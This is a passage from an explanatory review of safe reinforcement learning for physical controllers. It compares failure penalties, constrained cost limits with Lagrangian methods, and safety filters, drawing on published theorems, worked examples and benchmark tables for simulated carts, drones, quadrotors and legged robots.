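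The task reward affects the threshold too. In another of their examples, a satellite has to hold a height of 10 and fails if it drops to 1 or climbs to 15. With a reward of 1 for resting at the target and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. The researchers then rewarded the satellite for being within 1 unit of the target at any speed, and the necessary penalty rose to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to avoid failure could still collect rewards as it passed. When they instead deducted reward for high speed and thruster use, the necessary penalty was 136, because failing ended the deductions. A designer can often lower the threshold by changing the task reward, for instance by rewarding only states from which the system can continue safely.

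Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure. If the designer penalises the cart as soon as its stopping distance exceeds the remaining track, the delay almost disappears, and so does the need for a huge penalty. However, the designer then needs the same stopping-distance formula that the filter uses.

### From an optimal controller to a trained one

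Both results describe the optimal policy, but training may not find it. They also offer no protection during training, when the policy still has to fail in order to learn. An arbitrarily large penalty adds noise to learning, and Massiani and colleagues warn that it can also lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. In practice, a designer therefore wants the smallest penalty that still makes the optimal policy safe.

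The threshold is difficult to find because its formula requires the longest time to failure and the lowest value of any state inside the safe set. An engineer who knew both would already know a lot about the safe set. The proof also treats the values inside and outside the set as independent, but a neural network computes both with the same weights. Training the network to predict a very low return just outside the edge of the set can change its predictions just inside. Massiani and colleagues call it an "important open question" whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for such a network.

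The shape of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties, such as those that grow with the square of the violation, generally match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. For example, suppose that going a distance x past a limit adds x to the reward and incurs a penalty of wx². The best choice is x = 1/(2w), which is past the limit for every finite w. If the penalty is wx instead, staying at the limit is best for any w above 1. The fixed penalty in the theorem has the same advantage, because even the smallest violation incurs the full penalty.

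Thomas and colleagues turn their bound into a training method that learns a model of the system from experience. The method sets C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far and assumes a value for H, which was 10 in their experiments. It trains the policy partly on ten-step simulations in the learned model, so the policy can learn from simulated failures as well as real ones. They prove that the chosen action is safe if the model's range of predictions always contains the true outcome, the controller plans for the worst prediction, and some action still looks good enough even then. In the experiments they averaged over the predictions instead, because planning for the worst was too cautious. Their simulated robots still had accidents, but far fewer than robots trained with competing methods, and they earned similar or better rewards.

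### Learning the penalty during training

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that works whatever the task reward is. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, so the definition still applies when no policy can avoid all risk. Their tasks have no discounting and end when the controller reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. In such a task, they prove, a penalty is large enough if it exceeds

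(r_max − r_min) × D/K

Here D, the diameter, is the longest average time any policy takes to reach an end state. K, the controllability, is the smallest amount by which a change of policy can alter the probability of ending safely. A policy that takes more risk can gain at most D times the range of rewards along the way, and it lowers its probability of ending safely by at least K. In a deterministic task, K is 1. If the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending by only one percentage point, K is 0.01 and the penalty has to be a hundred times larger.

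Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward. This is too strong, since a controller rewarded only for reaching a safe goal may go there without any penalty. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that is always large enough than as giving the smallest one that works for a particular task.

Calculating D and K directly would require knowing the outcome of every policy from every state, so their algorithm uses the return estimates that training already produces. It records the highest and lowest estimates so far and sets the penalty to the difference between them. If the estimates have ranged from −3 to 5, the next unsafe state receives a penalty of 8. The algorithm leaves K out, but each accident tends to lower the lowest estimate, so the penalty rises in systems where accidents keep happening.

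In a small grid with a lava cell, where a random move sometimes replaced the controller's own, the learned penalty grew as these slips became more frequent. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach goals without touching any hazard. It failed much less often with the learned penalty than with standard training or two methods that use a cost limit, but it also earned less reward. The algorithm permanently keeps the most extreme estimates it has made, so the penalty can only grow, and a single bad estimate early in training may leave it too large.

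### Randomness as a source of margin

A policy that is optimal under a penalty may operate at the edge of the safe set, where a small disturbance can cause a failure. *Viability of Future Actions* shows how entropy regularisation, a common training technique, can keep the policy further from that edge. The technique gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions. Entropy measures this variety. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and ln n if it picks among n actions with equal probability. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus.

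A grid with a cliff shows the mechanism. A controller usually has four moves, but only three are safe in a cell beside the cliff. The entropy of a safe policy is therefore at most ln 3 (1.10) in that cell, compared with ln 4 (1.39) elsewhere. At temperature α, the policy loses at least 0.29α of the possible entropy bonus with each step beside the cliff. The higher the temperature, the more reward the policy gives up to take a route with more safe moves.

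With the bonus, the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the expected return of that action, including later bonuses. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty makes the random policy completely safe. The researchers therefore prove two results that are weaker than the penalty theorem. A large enough penalty pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any level the designer chooses. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in every state of the safe set is safe, so the designer can train with the random policy and always take the most likely action afterward.

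The penalty has to grow with the temperature, α. If an unsafe action's q is 5 lower than a safe action's, the policy is 0.7 per cent as likely to choose it when α is 1, but 37 per cent as likely when α is 5. Raising the temperature to make the policy more robust can therefore make it less safe if the penalty stays the same.

The researchers trained a simulated pendulum without noise and rewarded it for leaning towards 40 degrees, further than its motor could safely hold it. Leaning beyond 90 degrees counted as failure and carried a penalty of 90. They then added random disturbances to its actions and ran 100 test episodes for each setting. Policies trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. A simulated hopping robot, with a penalty of 500, also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and at high temperatures training sometimes produced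 one that just stood still. The researchers prove that raising the temperature never lowers the total entropy that the best safe policy can expect to collect, but the evidence that such a policy also withstands stronger disturbances comes only from experiments like these. The disturbances affected only the actions, so the tests don't show how the policies would cope with a lasting change such as weaker brakes.

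### A rare failure with a tempting reward

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, offers a counterexample to the use of penalties for hard constraints. A controller repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky one. The risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε and breaks the constraint with probability ε, at a penalty of M. Its average reward is

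(1 − ε)G − εM

and it is worth taking as long as this is above zero, which is the case when ε is below G/(G + M). Besanson argues that, for any finite M, one can choose an ε small enough to make the reward-optimal policy break the constraint.

The same inequality can be solved for M. The safe action is better whenever

M > (1 − ε)G/ε

If G is 1 and ε is 0.001, the threshold penalty is 999. A penalty of 1,000 gives the risky action an average reward of 0.999 − 1, or −0.001, so the optimal policy never takes it. Repeating the choice doesn't change the threshold, because the risky action loses on average each time.

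Besanson's argument depends on fixing the penalty before choosing the failure probability ε. If ε is 0.0005, the threshold is 1,999 and the penalty of 1,000 is too small. The example shows that no single penalty is enough for every possible ε, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know how likely a violation is. But a designer who knows that the probability is at least one in a million can set the penalty M to a million, which is large enough.

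Besanson formally claims that in some settings no finite penalty can guarantee that every optimal policy satisfies a hard constraint, but leaves open whether some reward function can represent a constraint. The example doesn't support the formal claim for any single value of ε, so it doesn't show that penalties fail in a particular system with fixed probabilities. The example also doesn't conflict with the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, which covers deterministic systems.

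Their conclusion extends to systems with chance if the number of states and actions is finite and a completely safe policy exists. There are then only finitely many fixed policies, each assigning one action to each state. For each unsafe policy, dividing its advantage in return over the best safe policy by its probability of failure, discounted for the delay, gives the penalty that cancels the advantage. Any penalty above the largest of these makes every unsafe policy worse than the best safe one. The effects of rarity and delay on the required penalty multiply. At γ = 0.99, a failure that comes 500 steps later with a probability of one in a thousand needs a penalty of about 152,000 for every unit of extra return.

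Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of what Besanson's example does show. Suppose a designer has to fix a discounted reward without knowing the probability that each action leads to each state. For some tasks, whatever reward the designer picks, there are probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to reach a given goal. Alur and colleagues write that the proof is easy to adapt to tasks where the goal is to avoid a failure. The cause is again discounting, which can leave any event that comes late enough with almost no effect on the return.

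This obstacle disappears without discounting. If the controller receives a reward of 1 for every step until its first failure and 0 forever after, its expected long-run average reward is exactly the probability that it never fails, whatever the unknown probabilities are. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends average rewards to a much wider class of rules, such as returning to a charger again and again. But a reward of this kind ranks policies by safety alone, so the designer still has to decide how to combine it with the task.

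Not knowing ε is also a problem for other methods that learn from experience. A cost limit of zero, which Besanson prefers to a penalty, forbids the risky action however small ε is, but the controller can apply the limit only after it has encountered a violation. If it takes the risky action 1,000 times at ε = 0.001, there is a 37 per cent chance that it encounters none. Alur and colleagues prove that, for any learning algorithm, the size of the problem and the accuracy required are not enough to bound the number of unsatisfactory policies it will go through before it avoids failure about as reliably as possible.

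### When some risk is unavoidable

The finite-penalty theorem assumes that some policy never fails. A drone in gusty wind may not have one. Suppose it can stay at its base, where it earns nothing and has a 0.5 per cent chance of damage. It can also take a sheltered route that earns 10 at a risk of 1 per cent, or an exposed one that earns 12 at a risk of 2 per cent. If the penalty for damage is below 200, the exposed route has the highest average reward. Between 200 and 2,000 the sheltered route is best, and above 2,000 the drone stays at its base.

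Here, raising the penalty eventually stops the drone from doing any work. Massiani and colleagues expect this when random disturbances leave no state completely safe, and they suggest limiting the risk instead of penalising failure. An infinite penalty would be useless because it would give every option a return of minus infinity. *The Weakest Link* (2026) proves that ever larger penalties lead to a safe policy, but notes that the proof fails when no policy can satisfy the constraint. The theorem does not determine how much work is worth one damaged drone, so the designer has to decide.

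Thomas and colleagues outline a version of their bound for systems that involve chance. The designer accepts a risk of failure up to p, and any action with a higher risk must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula then works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, so the actions to rule out must be much riskier than the designer accepts. But they also state that q can't exceed p, so the condition never holds.

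Penalties are also hard to use when the designer wants to allow a specific amount of risk. Suppose the drone's owner accepts a 1.5 per cent chance of damage per flight. The best plan is to choose between the two routes at random with equal probability, which earns 11 on average at exactly that risk. No penalty reliably produces this plan. With a penalty below 200 the drone always takes the exposed route, and with one just above 200 it always takes the sheltered route. At exactly 200 both routes are worth 8, so every mixture of them is optimal. Training could then settle on the exposed route for every flight, at a risk of 2 per cent, and still have solved the penalised problem perfectly. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties alone are poorly suited to such problems.

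## The case for a separate cost limit during training

A drone owner who accepts a 1.5 per cent chance of damage per flight cannot reliably turn that figure into a penalty, but can count damage as a separate cost and limit its average to 0.015 per flight. Supporters of this approach agree that a controller can learn safety from experience, but they don't think the designer should have to express safety in units of reward.

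### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus one or more costs, each with its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost of a policy π in the same way as its expected return:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at each step. If J_R(π) is the expected return and d the limit, the problem is to

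maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but a constrained problem may not. The drone's best plan, for example, was to choose at random between a sheltered and an exposed route.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve such problems, combines the return and the cost into one quantity:

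L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the multiplier, is a penalty weight. Training improves the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, measures the policy's average cost, and then updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η sets how fast the weight λ changes. Suppose the limit is 25, λ is 0.5, η is 0.01 and the average cost of the latest runs is 40. The cost is 15 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.15 to 0.65. For a shortcut that brings 3 units of reward and 5 units of cost, this update lowers the net value from 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to 3 − 3.25 = −0.25, so training steers the policy away from it. If the average cost then drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05 to 0.60.

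The Lagrangian method is a form of penalty training in which the algorithm searches for the penalty weight. The policy can exceed the limit for a long time before the weight grows large enough. Constrained policy optimisation, the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every intermediate policy from exceeding the limit by much. It uses runs of the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect return and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated return among those that keep the estimated cost within the limit. It also caps the average difference between the old and new action probabilities at a small number δ, because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy.

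Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the added term is about 1,400 times ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows 140 units of cost above a limit of 25. It is too loose to certify a controller, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

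### Limits instead of weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find penalty weights by trial and error. A simulated video-game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99 per cent of the time. The researchers tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, all seven weights produced a policy that obeyed it. With the marker and lava rules, 2 of 49 combinations produced a policy that obeyed both and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations produced a policy that obeyed them all and did the task well.

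The researchers then replaced the penalties with limits. Each cost is 1 at any step where the character breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the fraction of time spent breaking it. The designer can therefore set the limit for lava before any training, in this case at 0.01, or 1% of steps. The earlier search for penalty weights failed, but it tried only seven values per weight and may have missed good ones. When the multipliers settle during Lagrangian training, their final values are also penalty weights, so part of the method's advantage is that it searches for weights more efficiently.

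Limits also caused problems. With five in force at once, the character learned to respect them all but failed completely to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99 per cent of attempts and using its multiplier to strengthen the main reward. In another test, they imposed an impossible limit, that the character never touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps. This limit's multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed. Rescaling the weights so that they always summed to 1 prevented the collapse.

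Work on legged robots gives the strongest practical evidence for limits. Engineers often train these robots with ten or more reward terms, and tuning the terms can take months. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept only three terms, for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the other requirements into 11 constraints, one of which allowed joint angles to leave their permitted range at most 2.5 per cent of the time. They trained controllers for seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, retuning one reward coefficient and adjusting some limits to suit each robot's body. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from a real robot, joint angles were outside the permitted range 0.7 per cent of the time.

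A limit should also still work when the task reward changes. If the drone's work doubles in value, the penalty needed to make it switch from the exposed route to the sheltered one doubles from 200 to 400, but the owner's limit of 1.5 per cent stays the same. Kim, Oh and colleagues tested this on one robot by doubling the reward's torque coefficient and, separately, its smoothness coefficient. The retrained controllers still met every constraint.

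The researchers also used the settings they had tuned for one robot to train a controller for another that was twice as heavy. The new controller followed speed commands about as well as the original when trained with constraints, but did much worse when trained with a conventional 12-term reward, because the size of each reward term depends on the robot's body. In a smaller demonstration, fixing three faults in a robot's gait took nine rounds of tuning with penalties and three with constraints. The researchers did the tuning themselves, so this illustrates the advantage but doesn't measure how much time other engineers would save.

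A random policy breaks many limits at the start of training. Kim, Oh and colleagues therefore raise each limit to just above the current cost and lower it as the policy improves. In *CaT* (2024), another project on legged robots, learning failed completely when the researchers enforced the constraints too strictly.

### What an average allows

It may not matter if a joint spends 2.5 per cent of its time outside a preferred range, but a limit of 0.01 crashes per run still allows one run in a hundred to end in a crash. A limit on the average cost also doesn't restrict how the cost is spread across runs. A controller that incurs no cost in nine runs and 250 units in the tenth meets a limit of 25.

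Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a crash at step 459 adds slightly less than 0.01 to the discounted cost, so a controller that crashes at that step in every run satisfies a discounted limit of 0.01. Designers can avoid this by limiting the undiscounted total, which is also what benchmarks usually report.

Other limits control the spread of costs across runs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers limits on the probability that a run exceeds its budget and on the average cost of the worst runs. The method adds the cost so far to the state, so the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs out, and penalises runs that go over. A stricter version, which *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes to Sootla and colleagues, aims to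 keep every run within budget by making the reward minus infinity once the budget is gone.

The simplest remedy is to set the limit to zero. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means that failures have probability zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that this is the right target when any failure is catastrophic, but that the usual algorithms handle it badly. The measured cost can never fall below a limit of zero, so a Lagrangian multiplier can rise but never come down. If it starts too low, the policy may stay unsafe, and if it starts too high, the policy may remain too cautious to do its task. Constrained policy optimisation ignores the reward and reduces cost as fast as possible whenever no small change would bring the cost down to the limit, and with a limit of zero it can spend much of training doing this.

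At each update, SB-TRPO estimates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve and requires only a fixed share of it, 75 per cent in the main experiments. It uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the best zero-cost policy if such a policy exists and the numbers of states and actions are finite. The version they ran relies on estimates and has weaker guarantees.

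### When no fixed weight works

Some limits can't be replaced by any fixed penalty. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an example small enough to check by hand. A robot patrols three rooms. From room 0 it must move to room 1 or room 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to room 0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of rooms 1 and 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in room 0. Choosing between its two options by coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each room.

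Weights can replace the two requirements. The robot then earns a reward of 1 for each step in room 0, λ₁ for each step in room 1 and λ₂ for each step in room 2.

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in room 0. That leaves half for two rooms that need two-thirds between them.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy stays in that room forever.
- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the best policies avoid the room with the lower weight.
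- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer the right one.

The Lagrangian method has the same problem with the drone. The weight rises while the policy takes the exposed route and falls while it takes the sheltered one, so the policy keeps switching. The average risk over many updates is close to the desired 1.5 per cent, but an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a drone that always takes the same route. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) criticise guarantees about averages over training more generally, because they let violations cancel out and don't deliver a single policy fit for use.

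Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train the policy with many different multiplier values as extra inputs, and keep updating the multipliers after training. λ₁ rises while the robot has spent too little time in room 1, so it records the shortfall. Once λ₁ passes 1 and is the larger weight, the robot goes to room 1 and stays until λ₁ drops again. The researchers prove that the long-run shares of time meet the requirements with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them all with some margin. In a larger simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

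This solution suits requirements where the robot can make up a shortfall later, but it can't make up for a crash. The example doesn't contradict the finite-penalty theorem of Massiani and colleagues, because that theorem is about avoiding failure altogether, while the patrol and the drone have to meet a specific intermediate level.

### How often trained controllers meet their limits

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested seven safety methods and one method that ignores cost on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A method passed a task if its average undiscounted cost per run stayed below 25. The table shows how many tasks each method passed at each level, and in how many of the 24 combinations of task and level it earned the highest reward among the methods that passed.

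| Method | Easiest (of 8) | Middle (of 8) | Hardest (of 8) | Highest safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ignored | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cost subtracted from reward | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Lagrangian with more responsive weight | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Remaining budget added to state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty that grows during violations (P3O) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Small policy steps under a cost limit (FOCOPS) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
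| Alternating reward and cost steps (CRPO) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method passed 23 of the 24 tasks but rarely earned the highest reward. Subtracting the cost from the reward worked on most of the easy tasks but failed on most of the hard ones. This supports the argument for an adaptive penalty weight, although a larger fixed penalty might have passed more tasks. The reward rankings are less reliable than the pass rates. On one task, changing a general training setting raised three methods' rewards from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader. Staying within the cost limit was also harder for controllers using camera images.

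A controller can pass such a test even if violations are common. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero for the ten methods they compared with SB-TRPO, and counted the runs without violations. In a task where a simulated car had to reach goals among hazards, SB-TRPO had no violations in 66 per cent of runs, compared with 45 per cent for a Lagrangian method. Constrained policy optimisation had none in 82 per cent, but its average reward was negative. SB-TRPO's average cost on this task was 18, which would have met a limit of 25 even though about a third of its runs contained violations.

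No method exceeded 93 per cent on the four hardest tasks, which involved reaching goals or pushing objects. When the researchers raised the competitors' limit to 15, violations became more common on the easier tasks, with little gain in reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to problems that all these methods share, such as infrequent cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend safeguards that operate while the controller is in use.

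## Safety and performance under the conditions of training

Researchers compare penalties, cost limits and filters by training controllers for the same task in different ways, testing them in the same simulator, and recording how often each one fails and how well it does the task. In these tests, controllers with a good filter have usually been both safer and better at the task than controllers trained with a penalty. But a large penalty has sometimes made controllers almost as safe, and a poor filter can reduce performance more than the penalty does.

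### An early comparison

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained controllers on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Crossing a boundary ended the episode (a single attempt at the task).

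Their filter, a "safety layer", needed no hand-written model. Before training, they ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and fitted a small neural network to predict how an action would change the distance to each boundary over one step. The prediction is linear in the action, so when only one boundary is close, the nearest allowed action has a simple formula:

a_safe = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C)/(g·g))

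For the ball on a line, c is its position, C is the limit and g is the predicted change in position per unit of velocity. Suppose the ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A proposed velocity of 1 would take the ball to 0.95, 0.05 past the limit. λ is therefore 5, and the layer cuts the velocity to 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9.

The controllers used for comparison had no safety layer but received a penalty whenever they came within a set margin of a boundary. The penalty was on the same scale as the task reward, 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. Dalal and colleagues tried six margins, trained ten controllers with each, and used the best margin for the comparison. Controllers with the layer never violated a constraint, whereas a significant share of episodes with the penalty ended in a violation at every margin. The best margin varied between tasks with no clear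 pattern. The penalty improved rewards in the ball tasks, though less than the layer did. In the spaceship tasks it made learning worse, and only controllers with the layer learned to reach the target.

This is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems, because the researchers tuned the margin but not the size of the penalty. The spaceship penalty may also have rewarded early crashes, much as in the satellite failures that Massiani and colleagues describe. A ship near a wall lost 1,000 points, as much as it could earn by reaching the target, and hitting the wall prevented further losses by ending the episode.

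The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 random episodes, which had no protection. The layer predicts only one step ahead, but it worked here because the researchers made it intervene early, at 0.1 units from the boundary in the ball tasks and 0.05 units from the wall in the spaceship tasks.

### Two penalties and four filters

Yun and colleagues tested eight methods on two tasks in which performance and safety conflict. In the lane-keeping task, a simulated vehicle has to follow a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of the lane. In the other task, a quadrotor has to fly a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but it must stay below a ceiling at 3 metres. In both, the task reward depends almost entirely on how closely the vehicle follows the path.

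Two of the methods subtract a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for every step outside the limits. Two others set a cost limit of zero. The remaining four, including the researchers' own PS2-RL, use filters. PS2-RL combines a trained fallback with a projection layer. Yun and colleagues trained ten controllers with each method, using different random seeds, and tested each controller in 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if the vehicle never crosses a limit. The errors in the table are root-mean-square distances from the path, averaged over the middle half of the ten controllers.

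| Method | Lane-keeping: safe episodes | Lane-keeping: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian, limit of zero | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation, limit of zero | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
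| Barrier-function filter (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Backup filter, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup filter, trained fallback (PS2-RL) | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

In the lane-keeping test, the path leaves the lane, so any controller that stays inside the lane has an error of at least 0.35 metres. A vehicle that ignores the path and drives straight down the middle has an error of 1.77 metres. PS2-RL's error is fairly close to the minimum, and the error of the controller trained with the large penalty is about halfway between the two figures. The barrier-function filter did no better than driving straight.

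The 1-point penalty was too small for this task. When the path is at its widest, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 points of reward per step. Leaving the lane to follow the path incurs a penalty of only 1 point, so training favours leaving. The penalty of 1,000 is more than a hundred times as large as this incentive.

Much of the policy's caution under the large penalty probably arises because these policies choose their actions partly at random during training. At the widest point, driving 1.8 metres from the centre instead of 1.0 metres gains about 27 points per step, but a 3 per cent chance of slipping over the edge loses 30 on average, so a partly random policy scores better by staying away from the edge. Without this randomness, an oversized penalty would in theory do no harm, because the best policy never incurs it. A penalty of 20 or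 50 would also have outweighed the 7.6 points and given the policy less reason to be cautious. Yun and colleagues didn't try any value between 1 and 1,000, so we don't know how close a well-tuned penalty would have come to PS2-RL.

On the quadrotor, the controller trained with the large penalty failed in about one episode in a thousand, and its worst overshoot was 4 millimetres, which is good enough for many purposes. On lane-keeping, the large penalty led to no failures in 10,000 episodes, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. PS2-RL's test results have the same statistical limit, but the method also has a proof of safety. The proof matters most for standards like the one accident in a billion attempts that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss, which no test of this size could confirm.

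The cost-limit methods did badly on both tasks. This fits the criticism by Wagner and colleagues that the usual algorithms handle a limit of zero poorly.

### Why the filters differed so much

A filter didn't guarantee good performance. On the quadrotor, three of the four filters led to a larger position error than the penalty of 1,000 did. The barrier-function filter prevented every violation on both tasks, but on lane-keeping it also led to a larger error than that penalty did.

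Yun and colleagues attribute the poor tracking to the barrier functions. For lane-keeping, they computed a barrier function with an optimisation program, but it restricted the vehicle more than necessary. The quadrotor has ten state variables, which makes such a computation impractical, so they derived a condition from the height of the ceiling instead. That condition constrains only the thrust. Tilting also affects the quadrotor's height, but less directly, so the filter couldn't use it to keep the quadrotor below the ceiling.

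The performance of the backup filters depended heavily on the fallback. On the quadrotor task, the hand-designed fallback could recover from 60 per cent of the sampled states, and the trained one from 84 per cent. Near the ceiling, where the loop is hardest to fly safely, the figures were 36 and 69 per cent. Because the trained fallback could recover from more states, the filter needed to intervene less, and the position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. The error with the hand-designed fallback was slightly larger than the 1.14 metres with the large penalty, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the filtered controllers matched the path's speed and orientation better.

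Model predictive shielding failed in 2.2 per cent of lane-keeping episodes, even though it had an exact model of the vehicle. Yun and colleagues think the cause was rapid switching between the policy and the fallback at the edge of the lane. When neither the current state nor the next one passed its test, this version of the filter applied a best-effort controller with no guarantee of success.

All four filters used the same equations of motion as the simulator, while the penalty-trained policies had no model. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of having a filter and knowing exactly how the vehicle moves. For the quadrotor, training PS2-RL's fallback took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and training its policy took nearly 13 hours. The finished controller took about 0.6 milliseconds per decision, well within the 20 milliseconds between actions.

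### Fair comparisons are rare

Unequal tuning is a common problem in this field. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published studies with the original code. When they corrected for unfair comparisons, almost all the improvements the studies attributed to safe training methods disappeared.

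They found that some studies started only the safe method's episodes from easier positions. Others tuned the safe method's settings but left ordinary training at its defaults, or let ordinary training continue after a crash, so that the policy had to learn to recover from situations where no real recovery was possible. Many also reported only one training run, although results can vary widely between runs.

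The comparison by Yun and colleagues avoids several of these faults. All methods had the same task rewards, starting positions and number of training runs, and on the quadrotor the penalty-trained policies started from the same kind of pre-trained tracker as PS2-RL. But they tried only two penalties, compared with six values of the barrier filter's main setting combined with two reward weights. Dalal and colleagues tried only one penalty size per task.

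### Robot cars and a comparison of filter types

Oh and colleagues used two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, to test their theory that a perfect filter does not reduce performance. In the Goal task, a small car had to reach a target without hitting pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, the car earned more reward for driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall.

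They trained a fallback policy and built two filters from it. One used simulation, as model predictive shielding does, and counted a stationary car as safe. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the car was still safe. For comparison, they trained controllers without a filter and ended the episode at any violation. Ending the episode works like a penalty because a car that crashes loses all the reward it could have earned later. They trained another set of controllers with constrained policy optimisation. Each method had five training runs.

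With the simulation-based filter, no run had a violation while the policy was learning its task. With the network-based filter, there were some violations, but fewer than with either method without a filter. Unfiltered controllers had fewer violations as training went on, so the loss of future reward did make them safer, but only after many crashes.

Controllers trained with either filter ended up with at least as much reward as the others. In the Circle task, the simulation-based filter led to faster learning and clearly higher reward, probably because an unprotected car is more likely to hit the wall when it drives faster. The filter made less difference in the Goal task, where the shortest route is often safe anyway. Oh and colleagues didn't test an explicit penalty. Ending an episode only takes away the reward the controller could still have earned, so a larger penalty might have prevented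 more crashes.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared masking, projection to the nearest safe action, and replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. In the main tests, the replacement action was picked at random.

The researchers compared three filters on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane. They computed one safe set for each task and used it for all three filters, so differences in the results came from how each filter changed actions. They used five training algorithms and ran each combination ten times. All three filters prevented every violation, while unfiltered controllers still committed some after their training had settled.

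On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection often leaves the system with few safe actions at the next step, as it did with the cart, which had to brake fully after its filter allowed the highest safe acceleration. A random safe action usually leaves more safe actions available. Projection also sometimes failed because small rounding errors left the optimisation problem without a solution.

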